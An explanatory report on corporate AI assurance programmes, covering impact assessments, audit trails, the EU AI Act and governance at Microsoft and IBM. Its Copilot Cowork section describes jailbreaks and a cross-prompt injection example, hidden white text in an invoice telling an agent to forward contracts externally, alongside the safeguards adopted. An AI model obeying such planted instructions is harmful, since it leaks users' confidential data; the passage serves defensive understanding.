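# Enterprise AI assurance programmes: model documentation, audit trails and impact assessments in practice

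## What a company's AI assurance programme consists of

An AI assurance programme is a company's ongoing process for checking its AI systems and keeping evidence of the checks. It covers systems the company builds (as developer) and systems it buys and uses (as deployer). The programme sets out which systems need close review, what reviewers must examine, who may approve or refuse a release, and which records the company keeps.

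The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy think tank, interviewed 20 organisations about their programmes, including Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. CIPL's *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024) sorts their practices under seven headings: leadership and oversight, risk assessment, policies and procedures, transparency, training, monitoring, and response to problems. CIPL chose organisations that had already shown commitment to the subject, and it relied on what they said and on documents they had published or provided. Its list is therefore a fair guide to what a full programme contains, but it does not show how many companies have one.

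### Assurance, testing, compliance and audit

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. All three are necessary, so a company that measures a system but tells nobody the results has not provided assurance.

Assurance is different from testing and compliance. Suppose a telephone company builds a tool that ranks customer complaints by urgency, so that staff answer the most urgent ones first. Testing means measuring how well the tool ranks complaints, for instance by comparing its ranking of old complaints with the judgement of experienced staff. Compliance means meeting a rule, such as a data protection law or the company's own policy on how long it keeps complaints. The tool could comply with every rule that applies to it and still rank complaints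 badly.

An audit is an independent check against criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as a qualified party examining an organisation's records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. Its glossary uses "assurance level" for the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve, which depends partly on the audit's scope, the auditor's access and the methods. If one auditor read only the telephone company's policy documents and another also ran the tool, both might report no problems, but the second report would deserve more confidence.

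Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish assurance from audit. Audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole activity, and CIPL found companies writing their own glossaries because their staff did not agree on terms.

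The attention to process rests on the assumption that a carefully built system will behave better. Kim and colleagues accept this common premise without trying to prove it, since proof would take long studies across many fields. They applied their own method to two real systems, one of them a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm, and interviewed six experts about it. Their work suggests that a structured review finds problems, but it does not establish whether the systems then do less harm, which is harder to show.

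### From registration to impact assessment

The telephone company's review begins when the product team registers the tool in the model inventory, the company's list of the AI systems it builds or uses. The entry lists the tool's owner, purpose, data sources and any supplier. Every later step depends on this clerical work, because nobody can review a system they do not know exists.

The next step is to set the tool's risk tier, which determines how much review it gets. The team answers a short questionnaire about who the tool affects, how serious a mistake could be and whether a person can correct it. Most of the organisations that CIPL interviewed judge the use rather than the underlying technology. The same language model could sort the company's internal newsletters, where an error would do little harm. If it ranks complaints, a customer whose medical alarm depends on a dead telephone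 line could end up at the bottom of the list. The reviewers put the tool in the middle tier and give their reasons in a tiering record. A low tier would have allowed a lighter review, in line with the UK government's advice to use fewer techniques for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones.

The middle tier requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system could affect, how, and what the company will do about it. It differs from an ordinary risk assessment, which also covers dangers to the company, such as bad publicity. For the complaint tool, the assessment lists customers with urgent faults, customers who write in a second language, and the staff whose working day the ranking will affect. It also lists remedies, including a fixed rule that sends any complaint mentioning a medical alarm straight to a person, whatever rank the tool gives it. Some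 companies have a standard form for this document, and Microsoft's is among the best known.

### Testing, and why accuracy is not enough

The team now writes a test plan and runs the tool on 5,000 old complaints, of which experienced staff had marked 150 as urgent. Accuracy, the share of all complaints that the tool labels correctly, is nearly useless here. A tool that marked nothing as urgent would label 4,850 complaints correctly, an accuracy of 97%, but miss every urgent complaint. So the testers count how many of the 150 urgent complaints the tool catches, which is 132, or 88%.

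Even the better figure, the 88% of urgent complaints that the tool catches, does not show whether the tool is fair. Fairness here means that the tool does not serve some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Of the 150 urgent complaints, fluent writers sent 120 and second-language writers sent 30. The tool catches 111 from the fluent writers (92.5%) and 21 from the second-language writers (70%), so it is four times as likely to miss an urgent complaint from a customer who writes in a second language.

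Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change. For example, a storm could cut thousands of lines, and within an hour the company could receive many short, misspelt messages from mobile phones. The tool's good score on old complaints from ordinary weeks gives little reason to trust it with these messages.

An AI system can have unintended consequences even when it works as designed. For example, customers may discover that threatening to cancel their contract moves their complaint up the queue. If many of them start doing this, a patient customer whose line is dead will wait longer. Tests on old complaints could not have revealed this problem, because customers wrote those complaints before there was a ranking to game.

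These aims can also conflict. Suppose the team lowers the threshold for "urgent" and catches six of the nine second-language complaints that the tool had missed, but also raises 200 false alarms, which delay everyone else. The test results measure the trade-off, but somebody with authority has to decide whether it is worth making and write down why.

Testing produces two documents. The test report records methods and results, including those for each group. The model documentation is the lasting record of the tool's purpose, data, test results and limits. Many developers publish a short version as a "model card", and IBM uses the name "factsheet". For a tool in a higher tier, the company would add validation, in which people sufficiently independent of the tool's developers check that it works for its intended use.

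### Approval and monitoring

Someone must then decide whether to approve the tool. The approval record lists who decided, the evidence they saw and the conditions they set. In the example, the tool may run in one call centre for three months, staff must be able to see the whole list and reorder it, and the team must narrow the gap between the two groups of writers before any wider release. The record also includes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. About one urgent complaint in eight will still be ranked too low, and the head of customer service accepts this in writing so that a named person is responsible for the risk.

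After release, the team monitors the tool and keeps regular performance reports, incident reports, and a change log that shows when it altered the model or its threshold. A large change requires a new impact assessment and new tests. The tool should also log each ranking it makes. Together with the approval documents, this log forms the audit trail, the time-ordered records that let an outsider reconstruct what the system did, who approved it, and on what evidence.

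The audit trail is useful when something goes wrong. If a customer's urgent complaint sat in 412th place for two days, an investigator would need to find the ranking, the model version that produced it, the tests that version had passed and the name of the person who approved it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, similarly says that a company should be able to retrieve, for any AI output, the scores from the latest evaluation that covered that kind of request. The guide treats this as part of the system's design from the start, which is reasonable because nobody can later record what the software never logged. Logs can also have gaps that nobody notices, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

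### Who does the checking

Most large companies already divide such work using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's list of official pronouncements, *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the roles, which the revision left largely unchanged. Managers and operating staff own the risk and handle it day to day. Specialist risk functions give guidance, monitor and challenge. Internal audit gives independent assurance on how well the arrangement works, and it reports to the board of directors so that the managers it checks cannot easily silence it.

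*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns these roles in an AI company to the department that develops and operates the system, the risk management department and the internal audit department. At the telephone company, the product team owns the complaint tool and answers for its mistakes. A specialist function writes the tiering questionnaire and may dispute the product team's answers. Internal audit samples finished reviews to check whether the questionnaires were answered honestly, whether the conditions of approval took effect, and whether the specialists ever stopped anything. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) says internal audit's job is to "supervise the supervisors". Internal auditors may also give advice, but they may not take management decisions, because they would then be auditing themselves.

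An audit plan sets what internal audit reviews in a given year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how the chief audit executive proposes the plan and the board of directors approves it, and it suggests reviews at three levels: the model, the wider system around it, and the company's governance. Internal audit does not check a system that never enters the plan. The 2022 paper similarly found that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but that these teams often neglected AI's risks to society. It argued that research laboratories, by contrast, needed to introduce internal audit for their AI work.

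The specialist function is often an assurance office, whose permanent staff keep the inventory, write the templates, train the product teams and chase missing documents. *AI Assurance* argues for central staff because product teams can then share test sets and tools that each would otherwise rebuild. A review board is a separate group of people from several functions, typically law, security, engineering and the business itself, who have other jobs and meet to advise on, approve or refuse proposed uses of AI. The office prepares the case on the complaint tool and the board decides it. A company can have only one of the two, but an office may then find problems and lack the authority to stop a release, and a board has to rely on whatever the product team chooses to bring.

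Companies can also use third parties for assurance. Kim and colleagues prefer them because they have fewer conflicts of interest, though they may not get to see data that an employee can open. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance providers face this obstacle because firms withhold information, either to protect commercial secrets or because they do not know what an assurer needs.

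### NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Few companies design a programme from scratch. CIPL's interviewees were preparing for three outside texts in particular, which differ in how binding they are.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability across the company. "Map" covers describing a system's purpose, setting and possible harms, as the impact assessment does for the complaint tool. "Measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead. The framework sets no pass marks, so a company that follows it still has to choose how large a gap between two groups of customers it will tolerate.

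ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess how its systems affect people and society, carry out internal audits, have top management review the results, and correct what fails. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements, and in Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks that such certifiers are competent. The certificate covers the management system and does not establish that any particular model is accurate or fair.

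The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls, but not ranking complaints to a telephone company. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, show that the system complies before it goes on the market, and afterwards monitor it and report serious incidents. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the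 system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Providers were to meet the Annex III requirements from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect a few days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of its remaining provisions, including transparency rules, since August 2026. Further prohibitions, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

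The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

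A company that wants to test whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently needs data on ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. The amending regulation extends that permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class, where the processing is strictly necessary. The timetable also gives systems already in use a broad exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities do not get that exemption, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

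## Microsoft: a central office, impact assessments and review of sensitive uses

Microsoft develops AI models, sells cloud services on which customers build their own AI systems, and adds AI features to its office software, search engine and web browser. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). One review board could not examine that many cases closely. Microsoft divides the work between a central office, which writes the rules and reviews the most sensitive uses, and staff in each division, who apply the rules to everything else.

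### Who is responsible for what

Microsoft's central office, the Office of Responsible AI, sets policy for the whole company, defines who does what, and advises product teams on the law. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company makes a new rule. The office identifies the need, for instance from a pre-release review or an incident, and consults researchers, engineers and lawyers. Meanwhile, a separate engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions that product teams will need to follow the rule.

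A Responsible AI Council oversees the programme and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead it. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, and each is responsible for their own group's compliance. Under each vice president, a division lead runs the daily work with the help of "champions", employees in the product groups who know the rules and advise their colleagues. The programme's leaders also report to the board of directors' Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

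This arrangement puts responsibility on people such as vice presidents, who can order engineers to fix a fault or delay a launch, which an adviser in a central office cannot easily do. But vice presidents are also responsible for getting products out, so somebody outside the product groups has to check the work. The Office of Responsible AI does some of this checking, as does the AI Red Team, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the red team works independently of the product teams and tests the models and products that Microsoft rates as high-risk. Product teams generally test the rest themselves, and reviewers look at the results before launch.

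Microsoft does not mention internal audit when it describes this structure. It presumably does some, because it holds certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires internal audits. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the certificates cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the Foundry development platform. It is not clear from the published descriptions what the internal auditors look at, or whether they ever examine the council's decisions.

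### The 2026 rewrite of the Responsible AI Standard

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published a second in 2022, with 17 goals on matters such as fairness, human oversight and monitoring. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and issued guidance on newer capabilities, including memory and agents, in 2024 and 2025. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, such as searching a mailbox, drafting a reply and sending it. A team that built an agent therefore had to read several later documents as well as the Standard.

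More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rewrite the Standard in the past year. The new version separates Microsoft's roles as developer and deployer of AI. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, with different requirements for models, platform services and finished applications. A new Deployer Chapter covers applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and gives to its staff or puts on its websites or in its products.

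Deployers need different rules from developers because they usually know less about how the system works. Under the Deployer Chapter, a team starts with the developer's documentation and checks whether its planned use falls into a restricted or sensitive category. It records the application in an internal register and assesses the risks of that use. It must also document the residual risk and the reason for going ahead, and monitor the application after launch.

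The rewrite also sorts requirements into two kinds. Core requirements apply to all models, all platform services or all applications. The first is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for further assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most capable models. For example, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers chatbots that remember their users and talk with them freely. The team that builds such a chatbot must prevent it from behaving as if it were human and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

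Microsoft can now change its rules for agents without revising the rest, which is useful when agents change every few months. But much more now depends on the first classification, because a team that overlooks its product's memory feature may never see the requirements for that feature.

### The impact assessment form

The main document in a product team's file has been the impact assessment. Microsoft (2022) released the public version of the form, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, four years before the rewrite, so the form teams fill in today may differ. A companion guide, also by Microsoft (2022), works through an invented example of a system that predicts how long surgical patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds.

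The first part of the form identifies the system. The team enters its name, authors, reviewers and release dates, describes in plain language what it does and why, and lists the countries and languages it will serve. The team then lists the intended uses, each defined by a user, a purpose and a setting. The hospital system has one main feature, the prediction, but two intended uses, because ward staff use it to allocate beds and administrators use it to schedule nurses' shifts. The team completes the second part of the form separately for each use, since a bad prediction harms a patient in the first case and a nurse in the second.

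The second part opens with fitness for purpose, which covers the problem the use solves and the evidence that will show the system solves it. The guide warns against outputs that do not measure what they appear to measure. For example, recognising smiles is not the same as recognising emotions.

Teams then fill in a table of stakeholders, with the possible benefits and harms for each. The guide treats this table as one of the most important parts of the assessment, and it prompts teams to include people who never use the system, such as patients' families. In the hospital example, the team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled operations. The system has less medical history for emergency patients, so its predictions for them may be worse, and the staff who read those predictions are under more stress. A patient with a scheduled operation might benefit from being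 able to arrange childcare, but might also lose the bed too early because nobody questioned a wrong prediction.

The fairness questions cover three kinds of harm: worse service for some groups, unfair allocation of things like jobs or healthcare, and outputs that stereotype or erase people. In the guide's example of unfair allocation, patients on low incomes may have a history of short hospital stays because they could not afford longer ones. A model trained on that history will predict short stays for similar patients, even those with severe health needs, and the hospital may then give them less access to beds. Testing the model only against past records could give it a high accuracy score for reproducing this harmful pattern, since poor patients really did leave early.

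The second part ends with four multiple-choice questions about how mature the technology is, how complex the task is, how unpredictable the setting is, and what role people play. The options for the last question range from people who respond only when they get an error alert to people who must approve every output before anything happens.

The third part is about what could go wrong. The team lists:

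- restricted uses, on which law or company policy sets limits;
- unsupported uses, which people might foreseeably try but for which the team has not designed or tested the system;
- known limitations, such as speech recognition that works badly in a noisy room;
- predictable failures and their effects, with false alarms and missed cases considered separately;
- misuse, whether deliberate or accidental;
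- any of the three triggers for a sensitive use review.

In the hospital example, an insurer that used the predicted length of stay to refuse payment for extra days would be putting the system to an unsupported use. An employee who hacked the system to change nurses' shifts would be misusing it.

In the fourth part, the team states what data the system needs and whether existing data sets are suitable. The guide gives the example of a length-of-stay model trained in British hospitals, which would need retraining before hospitals elsewhere could rely on it. In the fifth part, the team lists all the harms in one table, matches each with a goal in the 2022 Standard, and suggests initial mitigations. For the low-income patients, the plan is to compare predictions between groups and redesign the system if the comparisons confirm a gap. The team must update the form at least once a year, when it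 adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

The form makes a team think, before development begins, about people it might otherwise forget. It is much weaker as a record of a decision. It has no field for how likely or severe each harm is, or for who accepts the residual risk. Only the PM, the manager who runs the product or project, has to check that the form is complete. Reviewers confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", which could be true even of a system that should never be released. The new Deployer Chapter is a better record of the decision because it includes a written reason for going ahead.

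### A completed form

Microsoft's own completed assessments are mostly internal, but one from a public agency is available. In 2024 Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency, worked with Microsoft on GovGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about public services. The agency's staff filled in Microsoft's template, and the agency later released the result, *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, under New Zealand's freedom of information law. It is evidence of how a team outside Microsoft used the form, and Microsoft's own reviewers might have handled it differently.

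Some answers in the assessment are sensible. The chatbot drew only on public web pages, linked to its sources, and made users accept terms that warned them about its limits. Other answers are hard to reconcile with one another. The assessment states that people would use the chatbot's responses to make decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses, but later marks the goal for systems that inform decisions as not applicable because the responses did not count as advice. It names incorrect information as a predictable failure, yet the summary table, which should collect every harm, contains only "outputs containing biased information".

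Whitman and colleagues also answered "no" to all three triggers for sensitive use review, one of which covers effects on access to social welfare benefits and services. GovGPT's opening screen suggested the question "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?", so a reviewer could fairly have asked whether a wrong answer might cause someone to miss support they were due. In the released copy, the sign-off table is blank, the list of supported languages still contains the placeholder "[INSERT]", and the agency has withheld the stakeholder table.

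*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) may help explain such results. It cites earlier research in which developers often found it hard to begin an impact assessment and needed more guidance. Microsoft's guide offers plenty, with brainstorming exercises and prompts for each kind of harm. But guidance cannot ensure that a team's answers are consistent with one another, so someone outside the team has to read the form and object when they are not.

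### Article 27 and ISO/IEC 42005

The EU AI Act will require a similar document from some deployers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment describes the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Deployers must then report the results to the market surveillance authority. Microsoft's form covers benefits, evidence and design in more detail, but it has no field for complaints and normally stays inside the company. A deployer may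 rely on the provider's existing assessment, so a hospital or bank could build on Microsoft's work if Microsoft shared it. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires. It postponed Article 27 to December 2027, along with the other Annex III duties.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives organisations of any kind guidance on AI impact assessments. It covers the process (when to assess, who takes part, who approves) and the resulting document, which should address foreseeable uses and misuse, affected people, benefits, harms and remedies. These contents are close to those of Microsoft's form. The standard is voluntary, unlike Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Companies cannot seek certification against it, as they can with ISO/IEC 42001, because it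 contains no requirements.

### How a release reaches closer review

An employee planning a generative AI release answers a few factual questions, and software then assigns requirements to the release. Microsoft revised the assignment rules in the past year and added quality checks on the results.

Facts are easier to check than judgements. A team that wants to launch a product has an incentive to say it isn't high-risk, but a colleague can verify whether the product can send messages on a user's behalf. Microsoft used similar factual questions when the EU's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. It surveyed engineering teams about their existing systems, and experts read the answers and followed up on unclear ones. The questions stayed in the company's workflow tool for new systems. Microsoft uses software to select the requirements while people still review high-impact cases,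 whereas Meta has also automated some approvals.

A system needs the closer kind of review, a sensitive use review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities (as when a system prioritises access to healthcare), cause significant physical or psychological injury (as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might), or restrict human rights (as cameras with image recognition in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble). These criteria are broad because they include misuse. In the guide's hospital example, the team decides that every use it has thought of is sensitive, including shift scheduling.

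The Office of Responsible AI then works with the product team on what to change. Under the 2022 guide, a team must follow these reviewers' guidance to mitigate the harms of a sensitive use. Since 2025 the office has also run an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives advice on capabilities such as memory and computer use before any formal policy exists.

Microsoft has handled over 1,900 sensitive use cases since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. That is about nine a week, compared with nearly 50 a week for generative AI reviews in general. More than 30% of the sensitive cases involved agents or other autonomous features. (The report's summary page gives the 30% as a share of the 2,500 generative AI releases, but its two more detailed passages give it as a share of sensitive uses.) Nearly 30% were systems Microsoft built for a particular customer. About a fifth of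 those systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services.

### Copilot Cowork: an agent that can send email

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software. It carries out tasks that a user describes in ordinary language, such as finding a document and emailing it as an attachment, or rearranging a week of meetings.

Microsoft says Cowork went to sensitive use review because of its agentic capabilities. Agentic capability is not one of the three published criteria, and Microsoft does not explain which of them Cowork met. The reviewers may have reasoned that an agent with access to a company's files could foreseeably harm someone's job or rights, or the office may now review powerful agents routinely. Either practice would be defensible, but an outsider cannot predict from the criteria alone which products will get the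 closer review.

The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified several risks. One was jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get round a model's safety rules. Another was cross-prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. A human would not see the instruction, but an agent might follow it. The remaining risks were harmful content and poor accuracy or robustness, such as drifting from the task or making claims that the user's documents do not support.

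The product team then wrote tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork has only its user's permissions, so it cannot open a salary file that the user cannot open. It treats outside material with caution and flags suspected injections. It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, and it marks its output as AI-assisted.

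The most important safeguard is the approval prompt. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception is reasonable, since a person who has asked an agent to email the team does not want to be asked again. It should not weaken the protection against injection, because the user's instructions never included sending contracts to a stranger. But the prompt works only if people read it, and somebody who approves forty harmless actions a day may well approve the next one without looking. Microsoft gives no figures on how often users refuse.

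The test results also lack detail. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas while maintaining performance", but does not say what the comparison was, how many attacks the team tried, or how many succeeded. The team was right to test robustness and performance together, but readers cannot judge whether the remaining risk was small.

Microsoft released Cowork to customers in its Frontier programme for early users in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In between, the team could find problems that tests had missed while fewer people were exposed to them. Microsoft also published an application card, a form of model documentation that covers the finished product, including its intended uses and limitations.

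### Copilot Health: asking before answering

People ask Microsoft's consumer products over 50 million health questions a day. Copilot Health is a separate space within the Copilot chatbot where they can combine such questions with their medical records and wearable data. It also had a sensitive use review, and the reviewers' concerns are easier to see in this case.

The review of Copilot Health focused on two problems besides whether its answers were correct, one of which was where the answers came from. Even a correct statement is less useful if it is based on an unknown person's blog, because the user has no good way to check it or read further. The team adopted a US National Academy of Medicine framework for judging which health sources are credible. Copilot Health also shows material written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

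The other problem was that users leave out important information. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain and does not mention a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain usually comes from a strained muscle, but after a long flight it can be a sign of a blood clot, which can kill. A reply explaining muscle strain would be factually correct for the question as asked but dangerous for that user. The team therefore designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, about details such as how long a symptom has lasted and how bad it is. A test set of complete questions with known answers would not have revealed this problem.

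More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated Copilot Health's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Accessibility specialists joined early in its development. In May 2026 Microsoft opened the product to selected adult users in the United States. This limit is sound because Microsoft had studied the same population before release. The case study shows that Microsoft chose good evaluation criteria, but it omits the clinicians' scores, so readers cannot judge how well the product met them.

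### Refusals, changes and the 2023 layoffs

Nearly everything above comes from Microsoft itself. A thorough review can still have no effect, and the simplest check would be to count how often it stopped or changed something. Microsoft reports how many cases its reviewers handled in the year to June 2026, but its account of those reviews gives no figure for how many they refused, delayed or sent back for changes. Without any such figure, an outsider cannot tell whether the review is strict or lenient. A low number of refusals would not prove that it was weak, since teams may drop hopeless ideas before submitting them or fix problems along the way.

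Microsoft does publish outcomes for another part of its programme. Its security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft breaks these cases down by result, including the 28% that were not vulnerabilities. It could presumably publish a similar breakdown for sensitive uses.

There is some evidence that testing changes products, most clearly from MAI-Image-1, an image generator. Testers found that a request such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. Microsoft reports that the team made the safety filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless images, and judged this acceptable because of the risk to children. But Microsoft selected the case studies itself, and Cowork, Copilot Health and the image generator were all released. Some faults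 also get past the process. For example, outside researchers found that Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log was missing entries.

Earlier layoffs had raised doubts about how secure the programme was within the company. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. The layoffs came while Microsoft was adding OpenAI's models to its main products.

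Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI. It replied that it remained committed to developing AI safely, and that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the office who were accountable for its AI principles. That may well be true, but the former employees' complaint to Platformer was that product teams often did not know how the office's principles applied to their work. They said the ethics and society team had sat down with designers and engineers to show them.

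## IBM: an ethics board, contacts in each business unit and factsheets for models

IBM appoints people in each business unit, called AI ethics focal points, to help product teams apply its AI principles. Microsoft's ethics and society team gave its product teams similar help before the layoffs. IBM's focal points handle the simpler cases themselves and send the harder ones to a central board of senior staff.

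The board grew out of an informal group. Francesca Rossi joined IBM in 2015 to lead its work on AI ethics and began by gathering 40 colleagues, according to Fortune (2021). The AI Ethics Board received its mandate in 2019. IBM has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board, and it also covers other new technologies such as quantum computing. IBM now lists Rossi and Betsy Greytok as co-chairs. Rossi's earlier co-chair was Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Much of what outsiders know about the board's decisions comes from Montgomery's statements.

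### The four roles

A Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and helps set the company's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept in return for a benefit. The board writes the ethics policies and reviews difficult cases. It had about 20 members in 2021, all department leaders, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report on ethics committees at IBM, Google and Microsoft. In a review of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) quotes several members, including the chief sustainability officer, a senior researcher and the general manager for data and AI software products. The general manager has an interest in getting products to market, but probably also knows better than most members what engineers could change.

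The focal points are the third role, and the fourth is an advocacy network of employees who promote the principles among their colleagues and help with the board's projects. A project office connects the four roles. It helps prepare the board's agendas and keeps members informed about company strategy, according to an IBM article by Montgomery and Rossi.

### How a case reaches the board

Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* describes IBM's procedure, based on a case study by the research firm Gartner. When someone identifies a possible ethics problem, the business unit's focal point starts an assessment. A low-risk case can end there. For a higher-risk case, IBM completes a formal risk assessment and the focal point passes it to the board.

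Suppose an IBM consulting team wants to build a supermarket chain a tool that predicts which employees will resign. The focal point asks what data the tool needs, who will see the predictions, whether the tool would break privacy or employment law, and whether it fits IBM's principles, such as fairness and transparency. IBM's assessment also covers unintended secondary uses. A store manager might use the predictions to deny promotion to anyone who seemed likely to leave. The focal point could therefore propose a guardrail, such as showing managers only the number of predicted resignations at each store.

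The focal point also checks how the board handled similar cases, and whether the proposal is on a list of uses that always need the board's approval. Precedents save time and make it more likely that two business units with similar projects get similar answers. But the focal point belongs to the unit that wants the project, and the board may never hear of a case the focal point rates as low-risk. IBM's published criteria also require more judgement than Microsoft's factual questions, because one of IBM's criteria is whether the use could cause harm.

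IBM has connected these reviews to the systems its staff use for other work. It expanded its privacy programme into an Integrated Governance Program, which gives the company one view of the data and models it builds and uses, according to IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*. IBM's *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* describes a catalogue of models and data sets, cleared in advance, from which developers can also choose.

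An IBM employee with an idea for an AI tool used to spend two weeks going back and forth over the business case. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that the employee can now have a place to build it in five or six minutes, with the privacy and ethics reviews linked in. That figure measures only the time it takes to start building, not how long an ethics review takes or how thorough it is. IBM sells the governance software that the programme runs on, so its accounts of the programme also serve as advertising.

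### Facial recognition: two refusals and a later contract

In June 2020, as protests over the killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest such move yet by a large technology company.

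Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told a Senate subcommittee that the board "was central" to this decision and had considered the risks of the technology and the public debate about its use. But she co-chaired the board, and her testimony does not explain how it reached its view. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board proposed the withdrawal or supported something Krishna already wanted.

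Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined because people could do the checks by hand, which would intrude less on privacy and leave no photographs in an AI database. The board had compared the proposal with a simpler way of meeting the same need, a step that a review of the model's accuracy alone would not include.

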